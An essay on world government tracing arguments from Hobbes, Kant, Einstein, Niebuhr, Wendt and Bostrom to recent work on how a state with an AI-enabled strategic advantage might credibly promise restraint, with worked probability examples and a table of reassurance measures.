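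Hobbes saw that kings live in the same condition as individuals without a government, with forts on their borders and spies in their neighbours' countries. Yet he did not propose a sovereign over them. He thought rivalry between states did not cause the misery that those individuals suffer, because a king who arms against his rivals also protects his subjects' work and trade. His claim was about the wars of his time, and a war fought with thousands of nuclear warheads would leave little work or trade to protect.

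In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that reason requires states to submit to common laws, as individuals have done. But states did not want this, so he proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace among its members without the power to coerce them. He also thought that outsiders had no right to force a state into a larger union, because it already had its own legal order.

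Kant feared that one power might absorb all the others. He expected laws to lose force as the territory under them grew, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* connects this with Waltz's later warning that resistance to a world government might cause endless civil wars. It also describes Michael Walzer's objection that such a government could wipe out distinct cultures. A league like Kant's avoids these dangers, but its members can leave, as Japan left the League of Nations in 1933.

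### Einstein's appeal and the Soviet reply

Albert Einstein thought the atomic bomb had made national sovereignty too dangerous to keep. In a 1945 magazine article, reported in Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he proposed that the United States give the secret of the bomb to a world government. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found it and pool their military strength. Because the Soviet Union was the only one of the three without the secret, he wanted it to write the first draft of the constitution.

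Two years later he appealed to the UN in an open letter, reproduced in The Mahurangi Magazine as *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947). He argued that governments have to plan for war as long as no higher authority can protect them, and that these plans frighten other governments and make war more likely. He wanted the General Assembly to have authority over the Security Council, which the veto had paralysed, and to stay in session throughout the transition to a world government. Voters would elect the Assembly's delegates directly, so that delegates could follow their consciences instead of their governments.

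Einstein hoped the Soviet Union would join if it received a fair offer. If it still refused, he wanted the other countries to form a partial world government that included at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial and economic areas. This government would admit outside observers, keep membership open on equal terms, and never act as an alliance against the rest. But even if its constitution ruled out such an alliance, a union with most of the world's industry and its own army would look like a hostile one to anyone outside it.

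Four leading Soviet scientists, replying to Einstein in a Moscow magazine, argued that world government was a cover for capitalist monopolies that had outgrown their home markets (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948, *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*). Einstein answered that it was odd to oppose anarchy so passionately in economics and defend it just as passionately between states. His argument was stronger, but the Soviet Union had a practical reason to refuse. He conceded in his own letter that it was always in the minority on the Security Council, and in 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the American-based plan for atomic energy despite Soviet opposition. A world parliament, which would have had an army, would probably have outvoted the Soviet Union just as regularly.

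Supporters of world government also disagreed about whether to compel the Soviet Union to join. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* quotes letters from 1948 in which Einstein preferred to make membership attractive enough for the Soviet Union to join out of self-interest. Bertrand Russell had told him in 1947 that any attempt to conciliate the Soviet government was useless.

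### Niebuhr's objection

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought both sides of this debate misunderstood where authority comes from. In a 1942 essay that Providence (2017) reprinted, he complained that idealists planned a "central pool of power" without asking which streams would fill it. According to Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he developed the point in 1946, arguing that communities hold together for a long time before they write constitutions. The world as a whole had no such history, yet supporters of world government imagined nations signing a contract as the American states had done.

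Niebuhr put the objection most fully in his April 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that nobody can create a government merely by declaring one, although a tyrant can impose one, and that a government has limited power to unite a divided society. Police can deal with a few criminals because most people already accept the law. If a third of the population rejected it, enforcing it would amount to civil war. A world police force that tried to arrest the government of a great power would be in the same position.

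The European Union is partial evidence against his view. France and Germany were enemies in 1945, and shared laws and courts helped bring them closer to being a community. But this happened among neighbours under American protection, and the EU still has no army that could compel either of them.

Niebuhr regarded attempts to build a world community as almost inevitable, though dangerous, according to Sabella in *The Peril and Promise of World Community*. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, reports that by about 1960 both Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist scholar of the period, had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. This is consistent with Niebuhr's earlier view, since people may need a world government to survive and still be unable to create one.

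### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, tried to show that the missing community would grow by itself. The argument has five main steps:

1. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, as well as wanting safety and wealth. Groups that do not get this recognition keep struggling for it.
2. Because no authority stands above states, these struggles can lead to war, and military competition makes war steadily more destructive.
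3. As destructive weapons spread, weaker groups can do more harm, so great powers pay an increasing price for refusing to treat them as equals.
4. Any arrangement short of a world state is unstable, because it leaves some group's standing unprotected against a state that decides to use force.
5. A world state would have a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could guarantee recognition to everyone, so the pressure for further change would end.

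Wendt expects the world to pass through several stages on the way. States that once conquered one another freely begin to respect one another's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars. Later they settle disputes peacefully, then promise to defend one another, and finally give up the right to decide alone whether to go to war. Wars and accidents can delay or temporarily reverse the process, but Wendt thinks they cannot change where it ends.

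Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that the theory neglects human choice but also relies on it. Wendt became known for arguing that anarchy is whatever states make of it. If so, leaders could respond to the danger of war with something other than a world state, such as better deterrence or a stronger league. Wendt can reply that these choices would not last, but then his whole argument depends on the fourth step.

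That step is doubtful. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, which is a short time in history but long enough to show that anarchy can persist alongside very destructive weapons. The third step has a gap too, because great powers can respond to the spread of weapons by stopping weaker states from getting them, as they try to do through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last step assumes that recognition satisfies people, but in 2014 about 45 per cent of Scottish voters chose independence from a state that already treated them as full citizens.

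A war could also destroy civilisation before the process finished. Even if Wendt is right about the distant future, his theory is little help in predicting what governments will accept in the next few decades. In a lecture that Selke reported for a student newspaper, Wendt said that superpowers would find the theory hardest to accept because they "have the most to lose".

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

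In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from technology instead of history. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons have done harm without destroying civilization, partly because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could try to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would make it too. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might respond to the destruction of the first few cities by confiscating glass and batteries, searching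 homes and executing people for owning banned materials.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from carrying out illegal acts, and the world can't reliably solve global problems that involve vital security interests. People and governments also have widely differing motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

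A calculation with invented numbers shows why ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose that one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, which makes 80 people in a world of 8 billion. If the police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent. If they have a 99.9 per cent chance, it is still nearly 8 per cent. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people does no policing, nobody is trying to stop the four or so of the 80 who live there.

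To reach such success rates, a state would have to watch nearly everyone. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings, and officers would respond within minutes. Governments might also have to build the system before the dangerous technology arrived.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has seen no data showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads people to make bad general rules. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the danger is already growing, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden discovery, which would not appear in the data beforehand.

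### Does the need for a world body make one possible?

If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, civilisation needs strong policing and some way to make it work everywhere. But governments may not be able to create either, and whether they need a world state depends on who would misuse the technology.

If individuals could easily build nuclear weapons, they would threaten every government, including those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The five would have a strong shared reason to police their own people and to press weaker states to do the same, much as they did with Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. The Council can work in such a case because no permanent member would want to use its veto. Great powers might still distrust one another's policing and refuse outside inspection, but the world would not necessarily need a body that could defeat them in war.

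Bostrom also considers a technology that makes war more destructive and gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. The case for a body above the great powers is strongest here, because the great powers themselves would be the danger. They would also find it hardest to agree to such a body, because each would have reason to refuse an authority that could restrain it, even though it would have reason to want the others restrained.

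Narrower measures could also reduce the need for such a body. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would give only partial protection, but governments could introduce it without a world state or universal surveillance.

### A tyranny that nobody could leave

Einstein knew the main argument against his plan, that a world government could become tyrannical, but he feared another war more. "Do I fear the tyranny of a world government? Of course I do," he wrote in the 1945 article, as quoted in Green's *Albert Einstein* (2003).

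Albert Einstein's life shows what people would lose under a tyrannical world state. After Hitler came to power in 1933, the Nazis seized Einstein's house outside Berlin and blocked his bank account. He was abroad at the time and settled in the United States. Other countries later defeated the Nazi government. Under a world state, he would have had no other country to go to, and no foreign army could have overthrown the regime.

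How long a tyranny lasts can matter more than how likely it is to begin. Let q be the chance each year that a free world government turns into a tyranny, and e the chance each year that a tyranny ends. In the long run, the share of time that people spend under tyranny is

q / (q + e).

Suppose that in any year without a tyranny, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that one begins. If tyrannies last 20 years on average, the chance of one ending in a given year is 5 per cent, and people spend about 9 per cent of the time under one. If they last 500 years on average, the yearly chance of one ending falls to 0.2 per cent, and the share of time spent under tyranny rises to about 71 per cent.

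The surveillance Bostrom describes would probably lower e. A system that can find one would-be bomber among 100 million people can also find the organisers of a strike or an opposition party. Separate courts, elections and limits on what the body may police would help to protect freedom. But a body strong enough to make a nuclear power obey on one subject could force it to obey on others, whatever the body's founding treaty allowed.

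The size of the technological danger therefore matters. Extinction would be permanent, so a high and well-supported risk of it might justify accepting some risk of lasting tyranny. Bostrom's threshold is much lower, at the death of 15 per cent of humanity. That would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors could rebuild, and they might recover sooner than people could free themselves from a well-equipped world tyranny. Bostrom may be right that people who value living in a sovereign state would still choose world government over a nuclear holocaust, but that is a choice between two certain outcomes, and governments have to compare two uncertain risks. Nobody has shown that a danger of this kind is close enough, and hard enough to contain by narrower means, to justify a world state now.

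### World order through one state's dominance

A world state could begin without an agreement. In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) accepted that a world federation was essential to prevent a catastrophic war but thought a genuine one was not yet possible. He saw only two real alternatives, communist conquest or a democratic world order led by the United States and backed by atomic weapons. The first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly two years later.

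Some writers now expect AI to give one country a more lasting lead. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, in which a state could get its way through every form of power and stay in that position indefinitely. They argue that very capable AI could design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks and find ways to block nuclear retaliation. It is unclear whether this is possible. A country would have to be almost certain of stopping its rival's nuclear weapons, since even a few that got through could destroy its largest cities.

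A state that dominated all the others could govern them without their consent. But this would create the universal monarchy that Kant feared, under a government that answered only to its own citizens, if to anyone. Rivals might also go to war to prevent it, even if they were unsure that the state's advantage was real, if they thought waiting was riskier than fighting.

### Could the strongest state bind itself?

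In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reduce this risk of war by convincing other countries that it would not threaten their survival, or "trample" them, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

The change in power makes such a promise hard to believe, because a penalty that matters to the United States today might mean nothing to a country that no longer needed allies or trade. The promise is also hard to believe because governments change their minds or lose elections. The United States accepted the nuclear deal with Iran under one president and left it under the next.

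Patell and Guest use game theory to compare ways of making the promise credible. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government, and breaking a public promise would lose it 30 in reputation, it would still gain 70 by breaking the promise. The penalty works only if it is at least as large as the value of dominance. Spending 30 in advance to show good faith works even less well, because that money is gone whether or not the government later attacks. An aggressive government would willingly spend it to avoid an early war, so rivals can't tell from the spending which kind of government they face.

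However, a rival may not need complete reassurance. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that a preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100. It will then hold back if it puts the chance of being trampled below 20 per cent. Suppose it believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80 per cent chance that it would use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If American promises lowered the last figure to 60 per cent, the chance would fall to 18 per cent and the rival would hold back.

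Patell and Guest discuss both steps that the United States could take soon and ideas that would need new technology.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Respect for sovereignty in AI models' instructions | Models would tend to refuse to help trample other countries | Training is unreliable, and the government could retrain the models |
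| More power for Congress over the use of force | A president would find it harder to attack alone | Congress might approve of the attack |
| Escrow | The United States would keep AI chips abroad and lose them if it attacked | It might seize them, or no longer need them |
| "Active shields" | Weapons could fire only after an enemy attack | Rivals must trust the locks and know that no unlocked weapons exist |
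| Automatic degradation | An American first strike would disable key American systems | A false alarm could disable them in peacetime |

The measures in the first half of the table are the easiest to adopt and the easiest to reverse. Those in the second half would be stronger, but Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today, and are not sure that it should. These stronger measures would require the United States to give up much of its own sovereignty to protect that of others. They would also be difficult to verify, because rivals would need to know what America's declared AI systems could do and that it had no secret ones, which again raises the problem of hidden data centres.

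Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them, the United States would find it very hard to make a believable promise. Doing so might take several measures together as well as technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain, which they consider more realistic. That seems right, but uncertainty could also lead a rival to overestimate what Washington can do or intends to do. Chinese military researchers, for example, have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

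A promise of restraint would also be easier to believe before one country had a decisive lead. Until then, other states could punish the United States for breaking its promise, and a third country could hold American chips without fearing that they would be taken by force. But the United States would have less reason to make such a promise while its lead was small, which is when its rivals would be better able to enforce it.
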